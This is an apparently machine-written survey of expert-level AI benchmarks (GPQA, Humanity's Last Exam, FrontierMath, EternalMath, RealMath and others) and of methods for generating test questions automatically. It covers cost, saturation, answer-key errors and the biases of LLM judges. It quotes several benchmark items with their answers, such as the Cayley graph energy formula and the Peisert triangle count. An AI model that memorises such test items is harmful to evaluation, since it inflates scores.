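# Automatic generation of expert-level reasoning questions for testing language models

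## How expert-level benchmarks are written by hand, and what that costs

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that writes text in reply to text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions. Specialists wrote the best-known benchmarks for advanced reasoning in science and mathematics, composing each question from their own knowledge of a field. In automatic question generation, software does some or all of this writing, usually a language model working with documents, program code or other models. Researchers are interested in it because writing a test by hand can take hundreds of specialists, and because models have mastered some of these tests within three years of their release.

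An item is a question with its reference answer, and the answer key is the set of reference answers for all the items. To score a model, a researcher submits every question, compares each reply with the key and reports the percentage that match. This comparison needs rules about the form of the answer. For the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA, the marking code for Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard searches each reply for a set phrase followed by a letter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, gives no credit on GPQA for an answer in the wrong form, and a few weak models have scored below random guessing. Difficulty here means how often a stated group of models answers an item wrongly. It depends on the models as well as the item, so it falls as better models arrive, even if the question stays the same.

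### Expertise and obscurity

Writing a question that almost nobody can answer is easy. For example, one published question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam is about the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone in the tail of hummingbirds. A bird anatomist might know the number, but so might anyone with the right monograph open. A question is merely obscure if the only difficulty is finding a fact, whereas a clever person who lacked training in the field would fail to answer an expert-level question even with all the relevant pages to hand.

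David Rein and colleagues turned roughly this distinction into a procedure with GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), released in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each, which Inspect Evals' *GPQA* packages for other testers. Other specialists in the same field and skilled outsiders, who were doctoral candidates in other subjects, then attempted the questions. The outsiders were free to search the web. The specialists chose the keyed answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, according to a passage of the GPQA paper quoted in From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. Blind guessing gives 25%, so general ability and web search together added about nine percentage points to the outsiders' score.

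The specialists themselves scored only 65%, which raises doubts about the reliability of the answer key. Many of their misses were slips that they recognised afterwards, and excluding those raises the agreement to 74%. In the remaining cases, about a quarter of the total, a qualified person and the question's author reached different answers, and either might have been right.

Most testers therefore use a stricter selection, GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI, it contains the 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three outsiders did. That rule excludes more than half of the 448 questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the 65% and 34% scores under Diamond, but they belong to the wider collection. The expert score on Diamond would be higher, because its makers removed most of the questions that experts missed.

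From the New World argues that GPQA mostly tests retrieval, at a level beyond what existing search engines offer, rather than reasoning. A doctoral student can read a few dozen pages in a sitting, whereas a language model has trained on far more text than any person could search, so it may simply recall the specialist fact that the outsider failed to find. This objection seems right as far as it goes, because GPQA's procedure establishes what people need in order to answer, not how a model answers. Developers nonetheless quote the score as if it measured reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it offered a GPQA score of 87% as its evidence of graduate-level reasoning. A speaker gives this example in the FAR.AI talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* and adds that many other developers do the same.

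### Letting models reject the easy questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. They used models instead of human outsiders to throw out easy questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, explains why they created the benchmark. Models had passed 90% on popular academic benchmarks such as MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, so these tests no longer gave much information about the best models.

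Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam submitted questions with answers, and the organisers' system tested each question on several frontier models (the most capable then available). A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse than random guessing. Keeping only questions that chosen models get wrong is failure filtering, which most of the automatic methods also use. Human reviewers then graded the remaining questions against a rubric in two rounds. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report about 70,000 attempts at the model check, of which about 13,000 produced a question for review. The public benchmark holds 2,500 questions, or one for every 28 attempts.

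The reviewers spent three to five minutes on each question. In that time, a person with a graduate degree can tell whether a question is clear and whether the author's explanation looks sensible, but not rework a long derivation. Even at that pace, reviewing 13,000 questions once takes 650 to 1,080 hours of specialist time, and many questions went through more than one review.

Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Biology and medicine make up 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9%, and the humanities and social sciences another 9%. The rest covers chemistry, engineering and other subjects. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The others have a short exact answer, and because a correct answer can be written in several ways, a second language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether the reply matches the key. The organisers say that some questions require graduate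 training while others test knowledge of very specific topics. The hummingbird question therefore fits the collection, but readers can't tell from a score how much of it reflects expertise and how much reflects knowledge of obscure facts.

### Unpublished problems with answers that a program can check

Recall helps less with unpublished problems. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a benchmark of several hundred such problems, which more than 60 mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics typically needs hours to solve one, and days for the hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts the problems by level. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI added later, is research mathematics.

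Problem writers had to give every problem a definite mathematical object as its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression. A model may reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and must then submit a short function that returns the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* limits the function to 30 seconds of running time and awards it one point or none. A verifier, which is code that checks answers mechanically, removes the need for a grader who understands the mathematics and rules out arguments about wording. It also restricts what the problems can cover, since much of mathematics consists of proofs, which can't be reduced to a number.

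A verifier of this kind compares the model's answer with the author's. If the author has made a mistake, the verifier will mark the mistake as correct. FrontierMath had a review meant to prevent that. According to a summary on downes.ca, it checked problems for correctness, ambiguity and guessable answers, and rated their difficulty. In May 2026, a year and a half after the benchmark was announced, Epoch AI disclosed that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released in June, Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and deleted 12, together 42% of the original 350, leaving 338. Professionals had written these problems with care and other professionals had vetted them, so a comparison between human and automatic methods should not assume that hand-written answer keys are free of errors.

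### What is known about the cost

The best-documented cost is the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers offered $500,000 in total, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won nothing, so the average of $200 per question is misleading. About 1,000 people contributed, and most received co-authorship of the paper rather than prize money.

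Phan and colleagues don't report how many hours went into writing the questions, so the labour can only be guessed. As an illustration, if each of the 13,000 questions that reached review took two hours to write, the total would be 26,000 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work for one person. The prize pool would then amount to $19 an hour. This estimate leaves out reviewing, the organisers' salaries and the many attempted questions that the models answered correctly. The benchmark was affordable because academics did most of the work for free.

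Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath after the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. It does not give the price. Outsiders have estimated it at between $400,000 and $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. Neither end of that range is a safe estimate, and the upper end assumes a thousand problems, more than three times what OpenAI ordered. For a newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI names pay for mathematicians as its main cost, because the problems and their verifiers take a lot of labour to produce. It sells access to the verifiers to help fund more of this work.

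Each question in GPQA Diamond had an author, at least two expert validators and three people from outside the field. At least six highly educated people therefore worked on every question, including those that were not selected for Diamond. Running a benchmark accounts for very little of its cost. At the prices and reply lengths that Vals AI lists, the leading model on its table generates about $18 worth of text in one pass through Diamond's 198 questions.

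In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from the data company Surge warned against several common ways of saving money on question writing. These were using public data that models may already have seen, samples so small that the results are noisy, cheap writers who lack the expertise, and help from AI, which the speaker associated with circularity. Surge recommended paying for strong people. It sells specialist labour, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a vendor's slide is not enough evidence against AI assistance. The worry about circularity is still serious, because if a model can write a question and answer it correctly, it is not obvious how that question could be hard for the same model. Every method of automatic generation has to find some way around this problem.

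### How long the questions stayed hard

According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, the strongest set-up built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark appeared. By 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table with 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had 95.20%, Grok 4.6 had 94.70%, and the tenth model on the table had 93.18%.

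The spread among those ten is 2.3 percentage points, or between four and five questions. Chance alone would produce differences of that size. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 198, this is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. The order of the top ten is therefore almost uninformative. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that top scores are so close to the maximum, or to one another, that it no longer separates the models. Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond for this reason and does not run it on new releases, so the newest models are missing from the table.

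Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer. At its release, GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fewer than 10%. These scores were low partly because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer, so they do not measure how far those models were from human experts. In September 2026 the organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, after outside checkers had disputed many of the chemistry and biology answers. On this subset, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 71.3% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the question set changed, but HLE-Diamond still separates the current models. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the top score,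 so Claude's lead is too large to be sampling noise. The order of GPT and Gemini is uncertain, and Qwen is far behind all three.

In November 2024, no model solved as much as 2% of the problems in FrontierMath. Eleven months later, models had collectively solved 57% of them at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, though no single model had necessarily solved that many. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index that Epoch AI compiles from mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI also began testing models in January 2026 on a collection of problems that no human has solved. In September it announced a set of 68 open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, stated in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. Nobody has a reference answer for these unsolved problems, so a program has to be able to check whether a proposed solution is correct.

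Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Greg Burnham, concludes from such histories that the familiar recipe for benchmarks is obsolete. That recipe is text-only tasks that an expert can finish in several hours and a tester can grade easily. Burnham says its replacement will take more time and money to build. Automatic generation is partly a bet that he is wrong about the recipe, and that software can keep producing short, easily graded text questions faster than models learn to answer them.

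### Four conditions that a question must meet at once

The answer key must be correct. If it is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct answer and may gain one for giving the same wrong answer as the question writer. This risk is greater for more advanced questions, because fewer people can spot the error.

The question must also be difficult for current models. Failure filtering ensures this only at the time of writing, and only for the models used in the filter. But difficulty is of little use unless the question separates strong models from weak ones, a property that test designers call discrimination. Suppose five strong models and five weak ones attempt an item. If all the strong models answer correctly and all the weak ones fail, the item's difficulty is 50% and its discrimination is as high as possible. If the five failures are instead spread across both groups, the difficulty is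 the same, but the item adds only noise to the ranking. An item that all ten models fail has the highest possible difficulty but doesn't help rank them. The failure rate alone doesn't show whether such an item is an excellent question that a better model could answer or a question with a wrong answer key.

Finally, the questions must be free of contamination, which is a model's exposure, in training or during the test, to the questions or to material that gives away their answers. Contamination lets a model score by memory. It can happen by accident, because developers gather so much training text that keeping public questions out takes deliberate effort, as the Surge speaker also pointed out. GPQA asks people not to reprint its questions. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam hold back a private set to check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public one. Epoch AI has published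 only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but who can see the rest depends on who paid for the work. Under the agreement that Epoch AI disclosed, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50 of them.

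## Turning research theorems into questions with computable answers

A published theorem is a problem that somebody has already solved, with a written proof that referees have read if it appeared in a journal. A benchmark maker can therefore take an answer from a paper instead of paying a specialist to invent and solve a problem, which is what Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Writing questions whose answers rest on a given document is called source-grounded generation. Mathematicians publish about 300,000 papers a year, according to *EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so there are many theorems to draw on.

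Most theorems don't suit questions with computable answers. Many state that an object exists or that one quantity is smaller than another, so a solver can only answer with a proof. Ma's team, mostly at the Chinese technology company Tencent, kept only theorems that yield a definite quantity. Their models and code turn each theorem into a question whose answer is a number or formula.

### From paper to program

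The team gathered about 400 articles from the preceding year, from leading journals and from preprints they had vetted. They looked for results with an explicit input and output, of the form "under conditions B, compute the object C". The collection is 11.9% partial differential equations, 9.8% combinatorics and 7.0% group theory.

Four agents, each with its own narrow instructions, then turn the papers into questions. The classification agent receives a paper and returns up to three codes from the standard subject catalogue of mathematics. This step removes papers on history, education and general topics.

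The template agent receives the paper and returns a template, which is a question with variable parameters that can produce many concrete items. Each template is a structured record containing the permitted range of each parameter, the question text with gaps for the values, a worked solution in prose, the same solution as code, and a list of validity checks. The agent's instructions rule out proofs, true-or-false questions, hints such as "according to the theorem", and questions that can be answered by putting values straight into the paper's formula. They also encourage irrelevant conditions as distractors. Ma and colleagues limited the output to two or three templates per paper and discarded text to which the model had assigned an average log-probability below −1, or roughly a 37% chance for a typical word fragment. This left 891 templates.

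The translator agent turns a template into a Python script that chooses parameter values, inserts them into the question and calculates the answers, ten items at a time. The execution agent then runs the script in an isolated environment and rejects items if the code crashes, the parameters break their constraints or the answer fails a check.

The surviving items go through two more filters. The first removes near-copies of questions in public benchmarks. A program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction, so that questions with similar meanings get similar directions. It drops any item whose cosine similarity to a public question exceeds 0.85 (identical directions give 1). This doesn't stop two EternalMath items from resembling each other. The second filter removes only the items that five models all solved on every one of several attempts,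 which is a much milder form of failure filtering than that of Humanity's Last Exam.

### The energy of a Cayley graph

The team's worked example starts from a theorem by Mahdi Ebrahimi in the *Journal of Algebra*. There are *n*! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × *n*) ways to rearrange *n* objects. An *n*-cycle is a rearrangement that moves all the objects around a single loop. Drawing a point for each rearrangement and connecting two points whenever an *n*-cycle turns one into the other gives a Cayley graph, which represents a group in terms of some of its elements. A graph can also be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, and its energy is the sum of the absolute values of that matrix's eigenvalues. Ebrahimi's theorem implies that this graph's energy is 2^(*n*−1) × (*n*−1)! when *n* is prime.

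The template agent turned this article into a question that describes the graph, defines energy and asks for the graph's energy, where *n* is a prime between 5 and 400. The translator's script picks a prime and evaluates the formula. For *n* = 181 the answer is 2^180 × 180!, a number with 384 digits. A model may give the product or write out the number in full, because the marking code uses an algebra library to test whether two expressions are equal.

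The script evaluates the formula that the agent copied from the paper. It couldn't calculate the graph's energy directly for *n* = 181, since the graph has 181! points. The script's template lists three checks: *n* must be on a list of primes, the code must run, and the result must be positive. A wrong formula would pass all of them. Running code prevents arithmetic errors and makes the answer key reproducible, but the key is correct only if the theorem is correct and the agent read it correctly. A few lines of code could have provided a stronger check by computing the energy directly for *n* = 5, where the graph has only 120 points, and comparing it with the formula's result.

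In this case the formula is right, and proving it takes only textbook facts about the characters of the symmetric group, which are functions that summarise how the group can act on a vector space. A character of degree *d* contributes an eigenvalue *d*² times, and the eigenvalue equals (*n*−1)!/*d* multiplied by the character's value on an *n*-cycle. That value is zero except for *n* of the characters, where it is 1 or −1, and the degrees of those *n* characters are the binomial coefficients C(*n*−1, *k*) for *k* = 0, …, *n*−1. Hence

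energy = Σ *d*² × (*n*−1)!/*d* = (*n*−1)! × Σ C(*n*−1, *k*) = (*n*−1)! × 2^(*n*−1).

The derivation doesn't need *n* to be prime. So although the item comes from a recent paper, someone with graduate training in group theory could answer it without using any recent research.

A model can also reach the answer without a proof. For *n* = 3, 4 and 5 the energies are 8, 48 and 384. Dividing by (*n*−1)! gives 4, 8 and 16, which are successive powers of 2. Ma and colleagues print a failed reply in which a model tried this method but checked only *n* = 3, took the 4 to be a constant and answered 4 × 180!. The large parameter exposed that careless guess, but a model that had checked one or two more cases could have answered correctly without working out why the formula holds.

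The example is also hard to reconcile with the instructions to the template agent. Once the solver has recognised the graph, the official solution is to put *n* into the paper's formula. Changing the prime doesn't make a new question either. Anyone who can answer for 181 can answer for 179, so ten items from such a template give little more information than one.

### What the scores and the audit establish

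To check the key, experts answered a random sample of 100 items using only the question, then compared the script with the original theorem. Their answers matched the key in 98 cases. With this sample size, the true error rate could be from below 1% to about 7%, and it may be higher among the items that nearly all models fail. Re-deriving 100 research-level results is substantial expert work, though Ma and colleagues describe the human effort as lightweight and don't say how many hours it took.

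Of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.2 scored 49.4%, and most of the others scored below 40%. With a Python interpreter, GPT-5.2 scored 51.6%. If each template supplied one item, the standard error of either score would be about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the gain. Code may have helped so little because few of the errors were in calculation. In a manual review of 100 failures, the team counted 246 separate errors, of which 26 were calculation errors, about 45 came from missing specialist knowledge, and about 34 came from misunderstood concepts.

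The team also sorted items into tiers by how many of the five filter models solved them: none or one for Hard, two or three for Medium, and four or more for Easy. Just over half the items are Hard. On the Easy tier, GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both scored 94.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.8%. On the Hard tier, they scored 6.9%, 2.7% and 7.7%, respectively. The drop mostly follows from the sorting rule, because if at most one of the five models solves each Hard item, their average score on that tier can't exceed 20%.

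The open-book results are more puzzling. The models received the exact theorem, its definitions and excerpts from the paper, but their scores rose only slightly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models lack reasoning ability rather than knowledge. But with Ebrahimi's theorem in the prompt, the Cayley graph question requires little more than replacing *n* with 181. If most items were like that, open-book scores should have been close to 100%. Either the typical template is much harder than this one, or many answer keys don't follow from their theorems. The audit makes the first explanation more likely, but it is hard to be sure without open-book scores for each tier.

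The comparison of older and newer papers is weaker evidence still. The team split the items at December 2025, which they took to be the models' training cutoff (the date after which the training data contains little or nothing), and found almost no drop in scores on later papers. But two of the models have October and November 2025 in their version names, so their cutoffs must be earlier. Many of the "before" papers may also have been new to these two models, in which case similar scores are little evidence for or against contamination.

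Generating and validating one item cost less than $10 in model fees at Gemini 3 Pro prices, and further items from the same template cost almost nothing. At that rate, 891 items would cost at most about $9,000, compared with the $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam. The figure excludes the audit, the design of the pipeline, and the largest piece of expert labour, the research itself. The pipeline reuses results that mathematicians had already found and proved.

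Ma and colleagues believe the method could produce a million items, because about 95% of the suitable results they identify become valid problems. But suitable results can be rare, as they were in an older project.

### How many theorems qualify

Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, turned theorems into fixed question-and-answer pairs without templates or code. From one batch of 3,922 papers, dated May to September 2022, their software extracted 14,747 theorems. OpenAI's o3-mini judged that 407 of these had a single exact answer, and it wrote questions for 401. Another pass removed trivial questions and left 280, which is 1.9% of the theorems, or one question for every 14 papers.

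EternalMath has more than two templates per paper, about thirty times RealMath's yield. Part of the gap must come from choosing papers with computable results. EternalMath's template agent can also build a new problem around a theorem, while RealMath's questions stay close to the theorem's wording. This freedom produces more items but also more chances for the agent to misstate a condition.

The surviving 2% is not a representative sample of mathematics. Combinatorics, which is largely about counting, gains share at each stage and is a subject of 29% of the final questions from that batch. Partial differential equations, the largest field in EternalMath's paper collection, make up 1%. Zhang and colleagues excluded inequalities and asymptotic bounds because a model could give a weaker statement that is also true. They also excluded results whose whole interest lies in the proof, where a question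 asking only for the conclusion would be worthless as a test. Their example is a theorem that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly.

Some of the conversion rules also produce answers that are easy to guess. If a theorem states that two complicated expressions are equal, the rule is to ask for their difference, which is zero. If a theorem states that an equation has a unique solution but doesn't give it, the question becomes how many solutions there are. The triviality filter presumably removes many such questions, since it rejected 30% of the pairs in the 2022 batch, but it relies on the same kind of model that writes the questions.

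A model can sometimes derive a complicated-looking formula in one line of algebra from properties it remembers. One RealMath question asks for the number of triangles in a Peisert graph, a highly symmetrical network on *q* points. Every point in these graphs has (*q*−1)/2 neighbours, and two connected points have (*q*−5)/4 neighbours in common. Multiplying *q* by both numbers counts each triangle six times, so dividing by 6 gives the answer, *q*(*q*−1)(*q*−5)/48.

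Withholding the context tests recognition more directly. RealMath normally supplies the text of the paper up to the theorem, so that the model knows what the symbols mean. On the computer science questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42.3% with this text and about half that, 21.6%, without it. In some of the questions that models solved without context, the symbols were undefined, and the models had to infer their meaning. This doesn't prove that they had memorised the answers, because notation in a field is often conventional.

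The full benchmark has 633 questions from mathematics papers, 111 from computer science papers and 542 from the forum Mathematics Stack Exchange. On the mathematics papers, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 49.1%, and GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 12.5%. GPT-4o compared each reply with the answer key. People read every question from the papers before release and rejected about 6%, because the answer was not unique or the theorem was unsuitable. They did not re-prove the theorems, and many of the sources are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, so any error in a paper's theorem carries over into the answer key.

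### Asking for the proof

A question can also state the theorem and ask for a proof. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) does this with lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a main theorem. Because it doesn't need computable answers, it obtained about 400 lemmas from two weeks of preprints, about forty times the weekly yield of a comparable benchmark with final answers, which obtained 40 questions from two months.

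Lemmas are rarely self-contained. One of the paper's examples is "If *F* is reciprocal, then *G* and *H* are even", which makes no sense without definitions of *F*, *G* and *H*. A language model therefore reads the text before the lemma and adds the missing definitions, and a second call checks whether the statement is now self-contained. Mathematicians found that between 75.5% and 96.5% of the accepted lemmas were, depending on the models and the retrieval method. The rest were ill-posed, meaning that they lacked information a solver needed.

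The same example shows that a lemma from a research paper can be easy to prove. Reciprocal means that *F*(*x*) = *F*(1/*x*), and *G*(*t*) is defined as *F*(e^*t*). So *G*(−*t*) = *F*(1/e^*t*) = *F*(e^*t*) = *G*(*t*). Since *H* is *G* plus one, *H*(−*t*) = *H*(*t*) as well, which completes the proof. Without a difficulty filter, a benchmark of lemmas will mix routine proofs like this one with hard ones.

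Marking is the greater problem. An LLM judge reads each proof and accepts or rejects it. For 120 lemmas from the last week of April 2026, Peyronnet and colleagues had three models write proofs and the same three models mark them:

| Author of the proofs | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | Accepted by Gemini 3.1 | Accepted by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 44.2% |
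| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 40.9% |

GPT-5.5's score varies by 25 points depending on the judge, more than the difference between any two authors under the same judge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each ranked their own proofs first, although Gemini's ranking is based on only four proofs. The headline score of 40.8% comes from the strictest judge and is probably still too high. In an earlier round, mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83% of those the judges had accepted. They have not yet reviewed the April batch.

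The best score under the strictest judge was 12.3% in the first round, on papers from August 2025, and 29.6% in February 2026. Models improved in that period, but the team also changed its filters in February and replaced the judge in April, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its 398 tasks from main theorems rather than lemmas, using 138 papers from two 2026 conferences on theoretical computer science, STOC and COLT. The software adds definitions and assumptions and removes the paper's own lemmas. When the task is to find an algorithm, it also hides the solution, so a theorem about "Algorithm 1" becomes a statement that some algorithm with the same guarantee exists.

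In one task, a learner makes a prediction in each of *T* rounds after seeing another forecaster's prediction. The learner has a method whose total loss over *T* rounds exceeds that of the best fixed prediction by at most α(*T*), where α is a concave function. The solver must prove that the learner can come within *m* × α(*T*/*m*) of the loss the forecaster would have had if someone had replaced each of its *m* distinct predictions with the best fixed alternative in hindsight. One solution is to run a separate copy of the method for each distinct prediction. The bound on each copy's excess loss is α of the number of rounds it handles. Because α is concave, the sum of these bounds is greatest when the rounds are divided equally among the copies, which gives *m* × α(*T*/*m*).

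This could have been a question with a computable answer, asking how close the learner can come. But the task's background section quotes a lower bound of nearly the same form, so a model could copy that expression without thinking of any algorithm. The quotation isn't a problem when the task is to prove the bound.

Three calls to GPT-5.5 judge each proof, and two must accept it. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best on a single attempt without feedback, passing 6.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 18.8% when a second model criticised its drafts over ten rounds, and 23.6% when only one of five such runs had to succeed. The highest score, 25.4%, came from GPT-5.5 with a program that plans and revises intermediate steps, again with one success in five runs being enough. Best-of-five scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because each extra run gives the judges another chance to accept a bad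 proof.

Yang and colleagues checked only a small part of the benchmark by hand. They reviewed 61 of the 398 statements, including 21 that they had used to develop the rules, and found the other 40 all faithful to their papers. One author read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of about a quarter. They report no similar check of rejected proofs. When Claude Opus 4.8 marked the same submissions, the scores of two of the four workflows fell by 12 tasks, from 96 to 84 and from 84 to 72, while the other two rose slightly.

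### What a correct final answer leaves out

MathArena, a testing platform run largely from ETH Zurich, turns recent preprints into questions with three answer formats. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that drafts questions from the preprints' abstracts and checks them with a language model. A member of the team then reviews each question. In ArXivMath, the tested model must give a final answer. In ArXivLean, it must write a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. For BrokenArXiv, the generator alters a theorem to make it false, and the tested model passes if it declines to prove the altered version.

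GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on the 103 ArXivMath questions. The best score on EternalMath was 49.4%, by the older GPT-5.2. The two figures are not comparable, but they suggest that models are getting better at questions of this type quite quickly. On ArXivLean, GPT-5.5 proved 7 of 41 theorems. Much of the gap between its two results is due to Lean, where a single proof can take thousands of lines because nobody has yet added the necessary definitions. The gap therefore does not measure the share of final answers that models reach by guessing.

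BrokenArXiv, which tests models on false statements, gives a cleaner comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score about the same on ArXivMath (66.4% and 67.0%), but on BrokenArXiv GPT-5.4 passes 37.7% of the time and Gemini 16.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 answers 58.0% of the ArXivMath questions correctly and passes only 4.5% of BrokenArXiv. A model can evidently produce the right formula for many research results and still offer proofs of false statements, and a benchmark of final answers doesn't measure this.

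Marking is also much easier than for ordinary proofs, because the LLM judge only has to decide whether the reply claims to prove the statement. Dekoninck and colleagues found the judge almost perfectly accurate. Inequalities and existence results can qualify, since the format does not require a computable answer, but the altered statement must be definitely false if the original is true. The format tests whether a model notices a falsehood, not whether it could have proved the theorem.

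## Generating questions from textbooks, professional guidelines and other documents

Doctors, accountants, actuaries and most other professionals work from textbooks, standards and guidelines, which explain concepts and set out rules in prose rather than as theorems. A generator can write questions from these documents, but there is often no formula that code could evaluate to produce the answer key, so the key depends on how the generator interprets a passage.

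The closer a question stays to its source passage, the easier its answer is to check, but the more it tests reading or memory. Questions that require combining several ideas test more reasoning, but give the generator more chances to make a mistake.

### From a document to a set of questions

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) turns any collection of documents into a test. The program first converts each file to plain text and splits it into short passages. Given a long document whole, a model tends to write questions about the opening pages, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For one of its datasets, the K2 team cut 61.9 million documents into sections of at most 512 tokens and scored each section for quality. The team kept the 10.5% of documents that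 were long enough and whose sections scored well on average.

A passage can be hard to interpret on its own. A table of figures, for instance, may not name the company it describes. YourBench therefore has a model summarise the whole document, then gives the summary and the passage to several different models. These models write questions, each with an answer and exact quotations from the passage to support it.

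Multiple-choice questions also need wrong options. If one of four options is obviously wrong, guessing among the rest succeeds 33% of the time instead of 25%, and if a wrong option is defensible, the question is ill-posed. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) uses a separate model to write three wrong options for each question and note the misconception or slip that each is meant to catch.

The next step is to check the answer against the passage. YourBench compares each quotation with the source text, allowing for small differences, and drops a question if the average match falls below 85%. This catches invented quotations but not misread ones. For example, if the passage states that bond prices fall when interest rates rise, and the generator quotes that sentence to support the answer that prices rise, the question still passes because the quotation matches the source.

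Finally, YourBench removes duplicates by grouping questions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9 and keeping one from each group. Questions from larger groups get more weight, on the theory that ideas are important if several models generated questions about them. These may equally be the ideas that were easiest to write questions about.

Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators rate about 2,000 of the generated questions, with three ratings for each. Roughly 85% were valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the passage, but this standard does not measure difficulty. The share varied with the model that generated the questions and reached 96% for OpenAI's o3-mini, whose questions tended to be routine.

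### Reproducing the ranking of an older benchmark

The team also used YourBench to imitate seven subjects of the older benchmark MMLU, with a few Wikipedia pages per subject as source material. This cost less than $15 in total. The team then tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on both versions. The models ranked in the same order on both, based on their average scores across the seven subjects.

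This agreement is weaker than it looks. On the generated test, the models in second, third and fourth place averaged 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%. The standard error of each average is about 0.9 points, so these models could easily have ranked differently on another set of questions. The eight models also varied widely, scoring from 43% to 73%, and almost any sensible test would rank the strongest above the weakest. Across the 56 pairs of model and subject, the rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.30. YourBench separated strong models from weak ones overall, but this is little reason to trust its ranking in a single subject.

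The generated questions were harder on average, but not in every subject. Seven of the eight models did better on the generated virology questions than on the originals, although Shashidhar and colleagues describe the generated questions as consistently harder. In social science, seven models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated questions, although they ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and scored between 80% and 92% on the originals. Since a model ten times larger gained almost nothing, the questions the models missed probably depend on details of a particular Wikipedia page or have faulty answer keys, and neither would make them a better test of reasoning.

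### Writing the solution before the question

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, try to generate questions that can't be answered from a single sentence. Their framework, FLAME, uses textbooks chosen by a specialist in the subject. The books' parts become areas of the subject and their chapters become competencies, and the specialist spends a few hours resolving overlaps. The software removes introductory chapters, and also removes end-of-chapter exercises so that the generator doesn't copy them.

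Two models carry out most of the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the designer, reads a chapter and lists its concepts, rules and procedures, and how they depend on each other. It then writes and revises the questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the verifier, checks them. Using models from different companies makes them less likely to share blind spots.

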